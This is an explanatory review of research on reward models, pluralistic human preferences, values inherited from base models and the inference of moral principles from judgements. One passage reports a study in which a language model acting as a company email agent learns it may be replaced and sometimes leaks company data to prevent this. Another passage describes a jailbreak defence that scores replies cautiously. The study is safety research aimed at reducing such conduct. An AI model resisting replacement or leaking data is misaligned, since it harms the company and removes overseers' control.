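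H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

and the developer averages this over raters. With one or two votes per rater, the result is proportional to the win rate, so nothing changes. As d grows, it approaches the rater's true log odds. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two options, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this.

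That helps in theory, but measuring strong preferences takes many votes from each person. In the Pell Grant example, this method would need about 30 votes from each student before it ranked the grant first. Aiyer and Shao mention a dataset with fewer than three votes per user from LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Their result also assumes that repeated votes are independent, which isn't true of a student who remembers her last answer.

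These calculations also assume that a one-point difference means the same thing for every rater. Careful raters have larger gaps between their scores, so averaging everyone's scores gives them more influence, whether or not they care more.

### How raters disagree about harm

*PluriHarms* provides evidence on real disagreement. The researchers had a language model rewrite existing prompts at 11 levels of harmfulness, then selected 150, most of them borderline. Each of the 100 raters scored all 150. The researchers defined only the ends of the scale, with 0 as a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 as a request for help with trafficking children. The raters disagreed most about prompts written to be moderately to fairly harmful.

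Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those involving psychological and social harms got lower ones. These features mostly explain why one prompt scores higher than another. Disagreement between two people about the same prompt has to be explained by differences between the people, but raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores on average, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones.

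A rater's past judgements were much more informative. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 a hundred ratings and asked it to predict the ratings of the other 50 prompts. Its predictions missed individual raters' scores by 25 points out of 100 when the examples were average ratings, and by 20 when they were the rater's own. A summary of the rater's values written from those ratings worked less well, with an error of 23.

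This doesn't show that the model had learned each person's values. One of the most divisive prompts asks which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. Suppose one rater gives it 30 and another gives it 80. There are at least three explanations:

- They have different values, and the first cares more about access to information.
- They read the question differently. The first imagined a researcher asking it and the second imagined a teenager at risk, and they would agree if they knew who was asking.
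- They use the scale differently. Both find the prompt mildly worrying, but the second gives 80 to anything that worries her.

A personalised model can predict both raters in all three cases, since it can learn that the second rater tends to give high numbers. But the developer should respond differently to each case. If the raters' values conflict, the developer has to decide whose view should prevail. If they read the question differently, the developer should ask a clearer one, and if they only use the scale differently, a statistical correction is enough. Asking raters to compare responses avoids most problems with scale use, but it doesn't show whether they disagree because of their values or because they read the question differently. To find out, the developer could tell both raters who is asking and see whether their answers converge.

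### Whose opinions do models match?

Elle compared seven open reward models with survey data on 60 social groups in the United States, using 493 questions. Each comparison measured how closely the model's distribution over the possible answers matched the group's. The models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). On average, the models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views ranked lower.

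These rankings may partly reflect how divided each group is. If a reward model gives all answers nearly the same score, its shares will be nearly equal, and it will appear to match any group whose members are evenly split. A group that mostly agrees on one answer will look poorly represented, even if the model scores that answer slightly higher than the others. This could explain the low rank of groups with extreme views.

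Elle also tried describing a group in the prompt, or asking the reward model to answer as a member of that group. These prompts had little effect, and most models matched the target group better without them. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied chatbots rather than reward models. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas from Reddit, where users had judged whether the writer was in the wrong, and asked ten language models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. For the best individual models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but the difference rose to about 34 points on the dilemmas that split people most evenly.

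Some of this increase is arithmetic. A model that always sided with the majority would be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 50 points off when they split evenly. It's also unclear that a chatbot should reproduce the split. One that chose its verdict at random in proportion to public opinion would match the split perfectly, but the advice any one person got would depend on chance.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories, and the results are more worrying. The ten most common values in the models' explanations, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all value mentions. In people's explanations, the ten most common made up only 35%. So a user who asks a model about a contested dilemma may not hear considerations that many people would have raised.

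Training against a single score could contribute to such narrowness, though the study didn't test this. If raters split 60 to 40 between two replies, the fitted scores differ by 0.41. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and the penalty for drifting from it has a weight of 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's favourite 98% of the time.

### Alternatives to one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a distribution of scores. They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out of the model's input which criterion each rater had used. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop showed that the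 input lacked information that affected the ratings.

They then used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the average of each distribution instead gave 32%, worse than the standard model, so the improvement came from being cautious about disagreement. Such caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but on a political question it would favour replies that offend nobody.

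A wide distribution of scores indicates that judgements vary, but it doesn't show whether raters disagree with one another or are each unsure. It also doesn't show whether the people who dislike one reply are the same people who like another.

When developers know which question each rater was answering, they can fit separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and openly choose how to weigh one against the other. But the helpfulness score still combines ratings from people who understand "helpful" differently.

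A separate model for each person keeps the most information but needs many judgements from that person. Models for groups need fewer judgements per person, but they assume that a group's members agree. Demographic traits had only a weak effect in PluriHarms, which suggests that members of the same demographic group often disagree. Developers could instead try to infer groups from the judgements themselves. Gölz and colleagues consider this hopeless if raters are anonymous and make only one comparison each, but Shirali and colleagues show that even two judgements known to come from the same rater allow a partial correction.

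Language models can also be trained without scores. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that no alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the job example it would choose A, the majority's favourite. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average value when each person makes one comparison. But it can't measure strength of preference from such data either, and would still leave out the Pell Grant.

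### The case for a single score

A reward model that gives each response a single score is simple to train and use, and most raters supply too little data to train a separate model for each of them. A single score also works well where people broadly agree. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training data almost as well as the choices of raters in it.

A system also often needs one policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues point to cases where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A chatbot can adapt its tone to each user, but it shouldn't change its answer about whether a medicine is safe to match what each user wants to hear.

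A single policy has to combine people's preferences somehow, and the obvious alternatives to an average also have problems. Suppose a developer wants to protect minorities by choosing the reply whose lowest score from any group is highest. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of each group's scores, so adding 10 to every score from one group fits the data equally well but can stop that group from ever having the lowest score. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on these arbitrary zero points.

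The main argument against a single score is that it settles conflicts between people without anyone deciding how. In the Pell Grant example, the developers never chose to put a small convenience for well-off students ahead of a large benefit to poorer ones. They could keep the single score but also record who made each judgement and ask some raters the same question several times. This would help them tell whether an even split came from people who care a great deal or people who don't much care.

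## How much of what a reward model values comes from the ratings?

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so ratings are only part of what shapes it. People ask chatbots about almost anything, so a reward model has to score many answers unlike any that raters saw. Its scores for those answers depend partly on the language model it was copied from.

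In a simplified example, every pair has one answer that is warm and leaves decisions to the user and another that is cold and bossy, and raters pick the first 88% of the time. The ratings fix the combined effect of the two qualities at 2 points, but not how much each contributes. Training gives more credit to the quality that the base model represents more strongly. In a simple linear model whose weights all start at zero, if the base model represents the user's independence twice as strongly as warmth, independence gets 1.6 points and warmth gets 0.4. If it represents warmth twice as strongly, the scores are swapped.

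The two reward models fit the ratings equally well, but they make opposite predictions about a new kind of pair, in which a cold answer leaves the decision to the user and a warm answer makes it for them. One model predicts that raters will pick the cold answer 77% of the time, and the other predicts that they will pick the warm answer 77% of the time. Finding out which prediction is right would require ratings of pairs like this one rather than more ratings of the original kind.

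### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues (2025) found a way to see some of these differences. A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which contains about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers had a reward model score every token as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then sorted the tokens by score. Because they tried every token, they knew which one-token answers scored highest and lowest.

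They did this for ten open reward models that rank well on RewardBench. Two came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and its top answers also included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as your own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

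The lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma model gave them to slurs and words about violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code. The researchers suggested that the Gemma model was shaped more by training to avoid harm, and the Llama model more by training to be helpful. But they reported in a later paper that the developer used the same preference data for both, so different training aims can't be the whole explanation.

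Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appeared disproportionately in answers that raters had rejected as unsafe. If so, the models picked up this fault from the ratings by learning to link the words themselves with unsafe answers.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where 12,515 visitors had compared about 7,500 things and ideas from Wikipedia. Based on their average correlation of 0.55, two reward models would put a random pair of these items in the same order about 78% of the time. A reward model and the visitors would agree about 65% of the time. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first, while the visitors ranked "Universe" first. Visitors saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement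 between them and the models is unsurprising. But the models all got the same question, so this doesn't explain why they disagreed with each other.

The base model's share of the variation was less clear. Considered alone, the base model helped the researchers predict how similarly two reward models would rank the tokens. It added little once they included the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard, with a coefficient of 0.05 against 0.69 for leaderboard place. But the three highest-placed models were all large Gemma models, so leaderboard place, size and base model overlapped. Ten models also give only 45 pairs to compare.

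### Freedom and love

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the same ten models more systematically, using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of human concern. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "love". They also wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

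When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to agency words would rank them high in both cases. Some results for other values did not reverse. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did for both prompts.

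The contrast between freedom and love is easy to exaggerate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. In Llama models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models also favoured communion. In the Llama model that ranked "freedom" first, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "LOVE" scored 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means raters would choose "freedom" over "LOVE" 53% of the time. Lower-case "love" scored 2.28, so writing "love" in capitals raised the score about nine times as much as replacing "LOVE" with "freedom".

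The researchers next compared how likely the language models themselves, Llama and Gemma, were to give each word as an answer, and found the same differences between agency and communion. The differences appeared both in the versions the companies had tuned to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text.

They also used the idea behind direct preference optimisation, that the change in an answer's log probability during training acts as a reward. The same calculation can compare two unrelated models. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the researchers' score is

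½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first part keeps the comparison from filling up with tokens that neither model would ever produce. The second part is positive for words that Llama is more likely to use than Gemma. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

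### The same ratings on different base models

The evidence so far shows that the reward models resemble their base models. The strongest evidence that they inherited the difference comes from an experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same.

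The ratings did have an effect. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "decision". The two models' scores moved towards each other, as expected if the ratings contained some information about these values.

The researchers trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and the difference between Llama and Gemma became much smaller at around 100,000. Many developers could obtain that many comparisons, since Anthropic's dataset alone is larger. But a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and 106,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Qwen and Llama.

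The researchers also cite a pair of existing reward models that still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. This evidence is weaker, because the developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and that method may also preserve its values. The reward models in the original "freedom" and "love" example are of this type too. The researchers' own experiments have a milder version of the problem, because they trained a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged. Training the whole network might have removed more of the difference.

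The experiment also doesn't show that the whole difference came from pretraining. Both of its base models were instruction-tuned versions, which Meta and Google had already trained with human feedback. Some of what the new reward models inherited may therefore have come from those companies' raters. The differences in the earlier, untuned versions suggest that pretraining contributed, but don't show how much.

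Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used a similar design on a larger scale but measured accuracy rather than values. They trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. Replacing a Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%.

They also compared reward models built from versions of one Llama model at different stages of its training. After training on the same ratings, the reward model built from the untuned version ranked 65% of RewardBench's safety comparisons correctly, while the one built from a version that had learned to imitate example answers ranked 85% correctly. Much of the second model's accuracy on safety therefore came from its starting point, so inheriting something from the base model can help. Developers start from a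 language model because its knowledge helps the reward model score cases that raters never saw.

### From single words to full answers

Chatbots rarely answer in one word, and raters rarely judge such answers. A reward model's scores for single words may therefore show how it behaves in an unusual situation rather than what it rewards in practice.

Christian and colleagues tried to address this in 2025 by searching for longer answers with very high or low scores. They couldn't test every combination of tokens, so they used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical but still mentioned love or life. Surrounding "LOVE" with formatting marks raised its score from 4.6 to 9.0, a much larger difference than those between the top single words.

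The later paper cites these searches as early evidence that the results hold for longer answers. But the researchers ran them on only one reward model, built on Gemma, so the searches can't show whether Llama and Gemma reward models differ on longer answers in the same way as on single words.

There is also good evidence that the form of a test can change its result. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on moral questions. One test checked whether a model gave a higher score to the more pleasant of two situations. A 70-billion-parameter reward model did this 42% of the time when the prompt was a general question, and 69% of the time when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. In a test of everyday moral judgement, clearer instructions raised its accuracy from 39% to almost 100%. Someone who had seen only the first version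 of each test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model rewards.

The same researchers found more agreement on short stories about a character following or breaking a social norm. Five reward models, built on three families of language model, scored following the norm higher in 88% to 95% of cases. So the choice of base model may make little difference where nearly everyone agrees. It could matter more when a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near his parents, and one answer stresses his ambitions and the other his family. Scoring many such pairs with reward models trained on the same ratings would directly test whether the difference in single words carries over to full answers. Neither paper by Christian and colleagues includes this test.

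### Do the differences reach trained systems?

Reinforcement learning can magnify even the gap of 0.11 between "freedom" and "LOVE". With a drift penalty β of 0.1, training would, by calculation, triple the odds of "freedom" over "LOVE". Christian and colleagues say that the biases appear in meaningful ways in the language models trained on these scores, but they didn't check this by training any against their reward models. Their 2025 paper was more cautious and called the effect on trained systems unclear.

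In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave trained language models stories in which, for example, someone asks a friend what he thought of her cake. The model had to choose the friend's reply from options such as "amazing" and "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind.

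Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, using either direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. In every case, Qwen gave more weight than Llama to being informative. Changing the dataset shifted the weightings but did not make the two models converge.

This shows that a base model's leanings can survive preference training, but not that reward models pass them on. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning runs all used the same one, so the lasting differences must have come from the language models being trained. However, one result hints at an influence from the reward model. The researchers also estimated how informative, rather than kind, a speaker wants to appear. All four combinations of language model and dataset ended up with similar values after reinforcement learning, but not after direct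 preference optimisation.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied language models' full answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. The models mostly acquired their stances while learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. When one Llama model was trained on real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When it was trained on a different set of examples instead, that share barely changed, and the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Example answers can therefore override some of what a model learned from pretraining.

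Preference training usually changed these stances less. The researchers attribute this to standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same stance, so the comparisons contain little information about which stance raters favour. When the researchers built pairs with clearly opposed stances, preference training could change the model's views. But the standard data sometimes had a noticeable effect too. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points with reinforcement learning and by only 1 point with direct preference optimisation.

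### Separating inherited values from learned ones

Comparing existing reward models can't show where their values came from. In Elle's comparison of reward models with survey and chat data, how closely a model matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the social group. On one dataset, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the models differed in both their training data and their base models, and their scores had different scales.

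To separate the influence of the ratings from that of the base model, a developer should train several base models on each of several sets of ratings. The hypothetical numbers below show how far each reward model favours answers that stress independence over answers that stress family, converted to a common scale.

| | Ratings from group 1 | Ratings from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 2 | 1 |
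| Base model B | −1 | −2 |

Changing the base model moves the result by 3 points, while changing the ratings moves it by 1, so most of the difference comes from the base model. The developer should repeat each training run with different random starting conditions, since two reward models can differ by chance.

Another test is to train the same base model on the ratings with every choice reversed. If the reward model's preference for independence over family came from the ratings, it should now favour family. If it favours independence either way, the preference probably came from the base model. This test can't show that raters would endorse a learned value, because reversing the choices would also reverse what the model learned from raters' shortcuts.

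Raters might still share the inherited value, because people wrote most of the text that the base model learned from. The only way to find out is to ask the raters. If reward models trained on the same ratings but built on different base models rank two answers differently, the existing ratings don't determine which answer is better, so those answers are good ones to send to raters.

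## Can the principles behind moral judgements be read from a fitted model?

A rater usually has a reason for her verdict, but preference data contain only the verdict. Suppose a rater judges thousands of dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit either a child or a pensioner, and she always spares the child. She may think the car should spare whoever has more years left to live, or that adults owe children special protection. Both principles lead to the same verdict in every case she has seen. They lead to different verdicts if the child has only a few weeks to live and the other pedestrian is a healthy woman of 30.

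Bayes' rule shows why more dilemmas of the first kind don't help:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (chance of her verdicts under principle 1 ÷ chance under principle 2)

Both principles predict her verdicts equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million verdicts leave the odds unchanged. One principle can look more likely at the end only if it already did at the start. For a neural network, the starting odds come from what it learned before it was trained on any verdicts.

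### The same preferences with two explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with preferences about cheese. A person who prefers cream cheese to Brie may like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. The researchers wrote two "model specs", documents describing how a language model should behave. One explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by pro-American values.

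They then generated many documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of a Llama base model on each collection. Finally, they trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. When they asked about subjects those conversations hadn't covered, the first model preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

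Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both was not enough.

This was a toy experiment, and it used language models that imitate examples rather than reward models fitted to comparisons. But unlike in most studies of learned values, the researchers knew where each value came from. Someone who examined only the first finished model might conclude that the people who supplied the cheese preferences care about prices. That would describe the model correctly, but the preferences give no reason to believe it about the people.

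Li and colleagues also applied the method to a safety problem in which a language model, acting as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this, for example by leaking company data. Training on explanatory documents and then on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left rates of 48% and 14%.

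The documents' advantage shrank as the researchers added more conversations. With up to 80,000 examples, the second model did about as well when trained only on conversations with written reasoning. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Still, a model can apparently learn reasons from the examples as well as from separate documents. Most preference data consist of verdicts without reasons, which are the more difficult case.

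### Delphi and the limits of accuracy

The best-known early system for moral judgement was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. It gave verdicts on short descriptions of everyday conduct. Fitzgerald (2024) reports in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* that Delphi's developers trained it on more than 1.6 million labelled examples, and that it got 98.1% of two-way verdicts right, 4.3 points more than human raters.

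Delphi's accuracy showed that ordinary moral verdicts are regular enough for a machine to predict from text, but it didn't show that Delphi was wiser than the raters. If a test counts the most common verdict as correct, a model that always predicts that verdict will outscore any person who sometimes disagrees with the majority.

Critics objected that Delphi produced instructions, such as to do your homework, when its data showed only that certain raters approved of doing homework. Others pointed out that context can override almost any everyday rule. In 2022, researchers built a follow-up system, ClarifyDelphi, to take context into account.

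Fitzgerald measured this second weakness in a similar model. It was a classifier trained on Moral Stories, a dataset in which each entry gives a social norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action and its consequence. The classifier's original accuracy was 99.8%. Fitzgerald took 333 entries and edited them in several ways:

- Changing a few words so that the correct verdict reversed cut accuracy to as low as 51%.
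- Using loaded language to describe the same events cut it to 77%.
- Replacing the norm with a misleading one cut it only to 98.8%.

The 51% is easy to misread. A classifier that had ignored the edits would have given its old verdicts and got nearly everything wrong, so this one responded correctly to about half of them. But a model that had learned the principles behind the verdicts should have changed its verdict when the relevant facts changed, and kept it when only the tone did. (Fitzgerald wrote the edits and decided the new correct answers, so other people might dispute some of them.)

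The original 99.8% also depended heavily on how much information the classifier received. Such classifiers reached 84% when given only the action, 92% when also given the norm, and 99% when given the situation and consequences as well. When an action in a story ends badly, the expected verdict is often obvious, so a classifier can do well without identifying what made the action wrong.

### Finding what a simple model misses

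The best evidence that researchers can extract principles from moral judgements comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. People in more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions in it. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyses the roughly 15 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups are made up from 20 types of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals and dogs.

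They started with a simple model in which every number has a meaning. The value of saving one side is

v(side) = Σ u(i) × n(i) + Σ λ(m) × f(m)

Here n(i) is the number of characters of type i on that side, and u(i) is how much each of them counts. In the second sum, f(m) is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 otherwise, and λ(m) is the principle's weight. The researchers began with two principles. One penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it, and the other penalises a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance of saving the left side, using the values of the two sides as scores.

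The researchers also trained a neural network on the same information. The simple model has 22 adjustable numbers, while the network has over 3,000 and can combine its inputs in almost any way. With little data the simple model predicted better, but with enough data the network overtook it. On dilemmas that neither had seen, the network was right 76.8% of the time and the simple model 75.6%. People's choices therefore contained some pattern that the simple model missed.

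An obvious way to find the pattern is to look for dilemmas where the simple model's prediction is furthest from what people chose. But the largest differences may be noise. Suppose f is the true share of people who would make a given choice, y is the recorded share, and g is the simple model's prediction. If the noise in y is random, then

average (y − g)² = average (f − g)² + variance of the noise

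The more dilemmas there are, the more extreme the noisiest ones will be, so they come to dominate the top of the list. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's prediction, h, instead of with the data:

average (h − g)² = average [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)²]

The last two terms depend on the network's own error, h − f, which tends to shrink as the data grow. Once their sum falls below the variance of the noise, the network is a better guide than the data. Nobody knows f, so the researchers couldn't check this condition directly. They assumed it held once the network predicted better than the simple model.

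One dilemma shows why this helps. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In all 44 similar dilemmas the researchers found, between 11% and 26% of people chose to kill the humans. The 99.4% is almost certainly an error in the data, but it produced the largest gap between the simple model's predictions and the data. Someone who revised the model to close that gap would have added a principle that favours animals over humans.

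The differences between the simple model and the network were more informative. In one dilemma from Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths's preliminary paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. People saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value it assigned to the woman and the cat.

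Several of the largest differences involved a human and an animal, so the researchers added a principle that favours the human side in such dilemmas. They found a similar pattern with age. When the choice was between a man and a boy, people saved the boy 89% of the time, while the simple model predicted 58%. After adding new principles, they refitted the model, looked at where it still differed from the network, and repeated the process:

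| Model | Accuracy | Separation of the two choices (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and two principles | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| First round: six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Second round: finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Third round: combinations of two features | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Fourth round: combinations of three features | 76.8% | 0.830 |
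| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

Four rounds closed the whole gap in accuracy and 84% of the gap on the other measure. The gain of 1.2 points matters despite its size, because it is an average over millions of easy and hard dilemmas, and the simple model got the majority's verdict wrong in the case of the pregnant woman. No model could do much better overall, because people disagree. Predicting people's choices in each dilemma from their recorded choices in that same dilemma gives only 80.4% accuracy, and even this overestimates what a model could achieve, since it uses the answers it is predicting.

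People did an important part of the work of finding the six contrasts. The researchers looked at lists of dilemmas and described what they had in common, and nobody read the contrasts from the network's weights. An automatic search through all combinations of two or three of the original features did only a little better than the starting model. Giving the network the six contrasts as extra inputs improved it with small datasets but not with large ones, so it had apparently learned them already when it had enough data.

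The researchers also found fewer of these principles in the data than the table implies. They noticed two contrasts, humans against animals and old against young, recognised them as two of the six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, and added all six. The benefit also depends on the details of the analysis. The same six contrasts closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap in the preliminary paper, but a third in the later one.

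It is also unclear what the new terms represent. The humans-against-animals term might reflect a moral rule that human lives come first. Or people may focus on the most obvious difference between two groups and ignore other differences, such as who is crossing legally. Mixed groups could help separate these explanations. If one side has a man and a dog and the other has a woman and a cat, the contrast between humans and animals is gone, but someone with a rule about human lives still has to apply it to both sides.

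### What the new experiments added

Anyone who searches millions of decisions for patterns will find some that arose by chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three patterns from their model in new experiments, writing down their predictions in advance. They recruited about 2,000 people online and showed each person 28 dilemmas.

The first pattern was that the principle favouring humans over animals improved the model overall but made its predictions worse when the only human was a criminal. In the new experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a person, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They saved the criminal 11% to 28% less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

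The second concerned children who break the law. Suppose a car must hit either an old woman or a girl. In the simple model, adding an adult woman to each side changes nothing, because her value cancels out. People's choices in the Moral Machine data roughly matched this when the girl's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the girl's side was crossing illegally, people penalised it more if an adult was with her. The researchers predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in eight others. Three of the four differences appeared, and seven of the eight other comparisons showed no significant difference.

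The third concerned dilemmas without a crossing signal, where nobody knows whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. When the car was heading for the person people generally preferred to save (a woman rather than a man, or an athlete rather than a large person), respondents treated that person as about halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. When it was heading for the less preferred person, they treated that person almost as an illegal crosser. All eight predictions held, four that there would be a difference and four that there would be no significant difference.

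These experiments provided evidence that a better fit to the old data couldn't, because they used new participants, varied only the relevant features of the dilemmas, and tested predictions that could have failed. The predictions of no difference were especially useful, because a vague principle such as "people are harsher on adults" doesn't imply where the effect should disappear.

The experiments confirmed patterns in people's choices, but not the reasons for them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children because children often don't know they are doing wrong. People may instead blame the adult for leading the child into the road. A dilemma in which the adult is a stranger crossing a few steps away could distinguish between these explanations, because the stranger wouldn't have led the child into the road.

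The evidence about criminals has a similar gap. The researchers argue that people give criminals a low value and also withhold the protection they give other humans. Their case depends on the fitted model, which already had a value for criminals and still needed a special exception. The new experiment compared only humans with dogs, so a low value for criminals alone would have produced the same result.

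### When is it acceptable to jump a queue?

Studies of permissibility judgements can also be designed from the start to separate principles. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) used 25 scenarios to ask people whether someone may skip the line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, and kept the answers of 301 people. In one scenario, a customer has dropped his spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or someone simply wants a sandwich.

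The researchers considered three explanations from moral philosophy. People might follow a rule, such as that you have to wait unless you want something other than the main service. They might weigh the benefits and harms of the single act. Or they might ask what would happen if everyone in the same situation felt free to do it, which the researchers call universalisation. The researchers connect universalisation to contractualism, the view that morality depends on what people could agree to. To compare the explanations, they asked participants how much better or worse off skipping would leave the person who skipped, the people at various points in the line, and everyone in the line together. They also asked how things would go if everyone in that situation skipped.

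The simple rule failed because approval varied a lot both among scenarios in which the person wanted the main service and among those in which he didn't. Answers about everyone skipping the line correlated most strongly with the verdicts. Harm to others in the line also mattered, but the benefit to the person skipping didn't seem to, which is surprising because some scenarios involved urgent need.

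This result favours universalisation, but less clearly than it seems to. Participants predicted how much worse off customers would be if everyone in this situation skipped the line. Someone who cares only about consequences, but judges general practices rather than single acts, would ask the same question without considering agreement. People who had already decided that skipping was wrong may also have predicted worse results for that reason. This remains possible even though the order of the questions made no significant difference to the verdicts, because participants could have formed a view while reading the story.

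Awad and colleagues also argue that, because approval was a matter of degree and some scenarios divided participants, people weren't following a simple rule. But a group can be divided even if each person in it follows a simple rule. If 60% think the main service at a deli is buying food and 40% think it is any help from the cashier, a request for a spoon will divide them even if they all apply the same rule about the main service. The researchers acknowledge that people may interpret "main service" differently. Looking at each person's verdicts across all the scenarios would help show whether this explains the disagreement.

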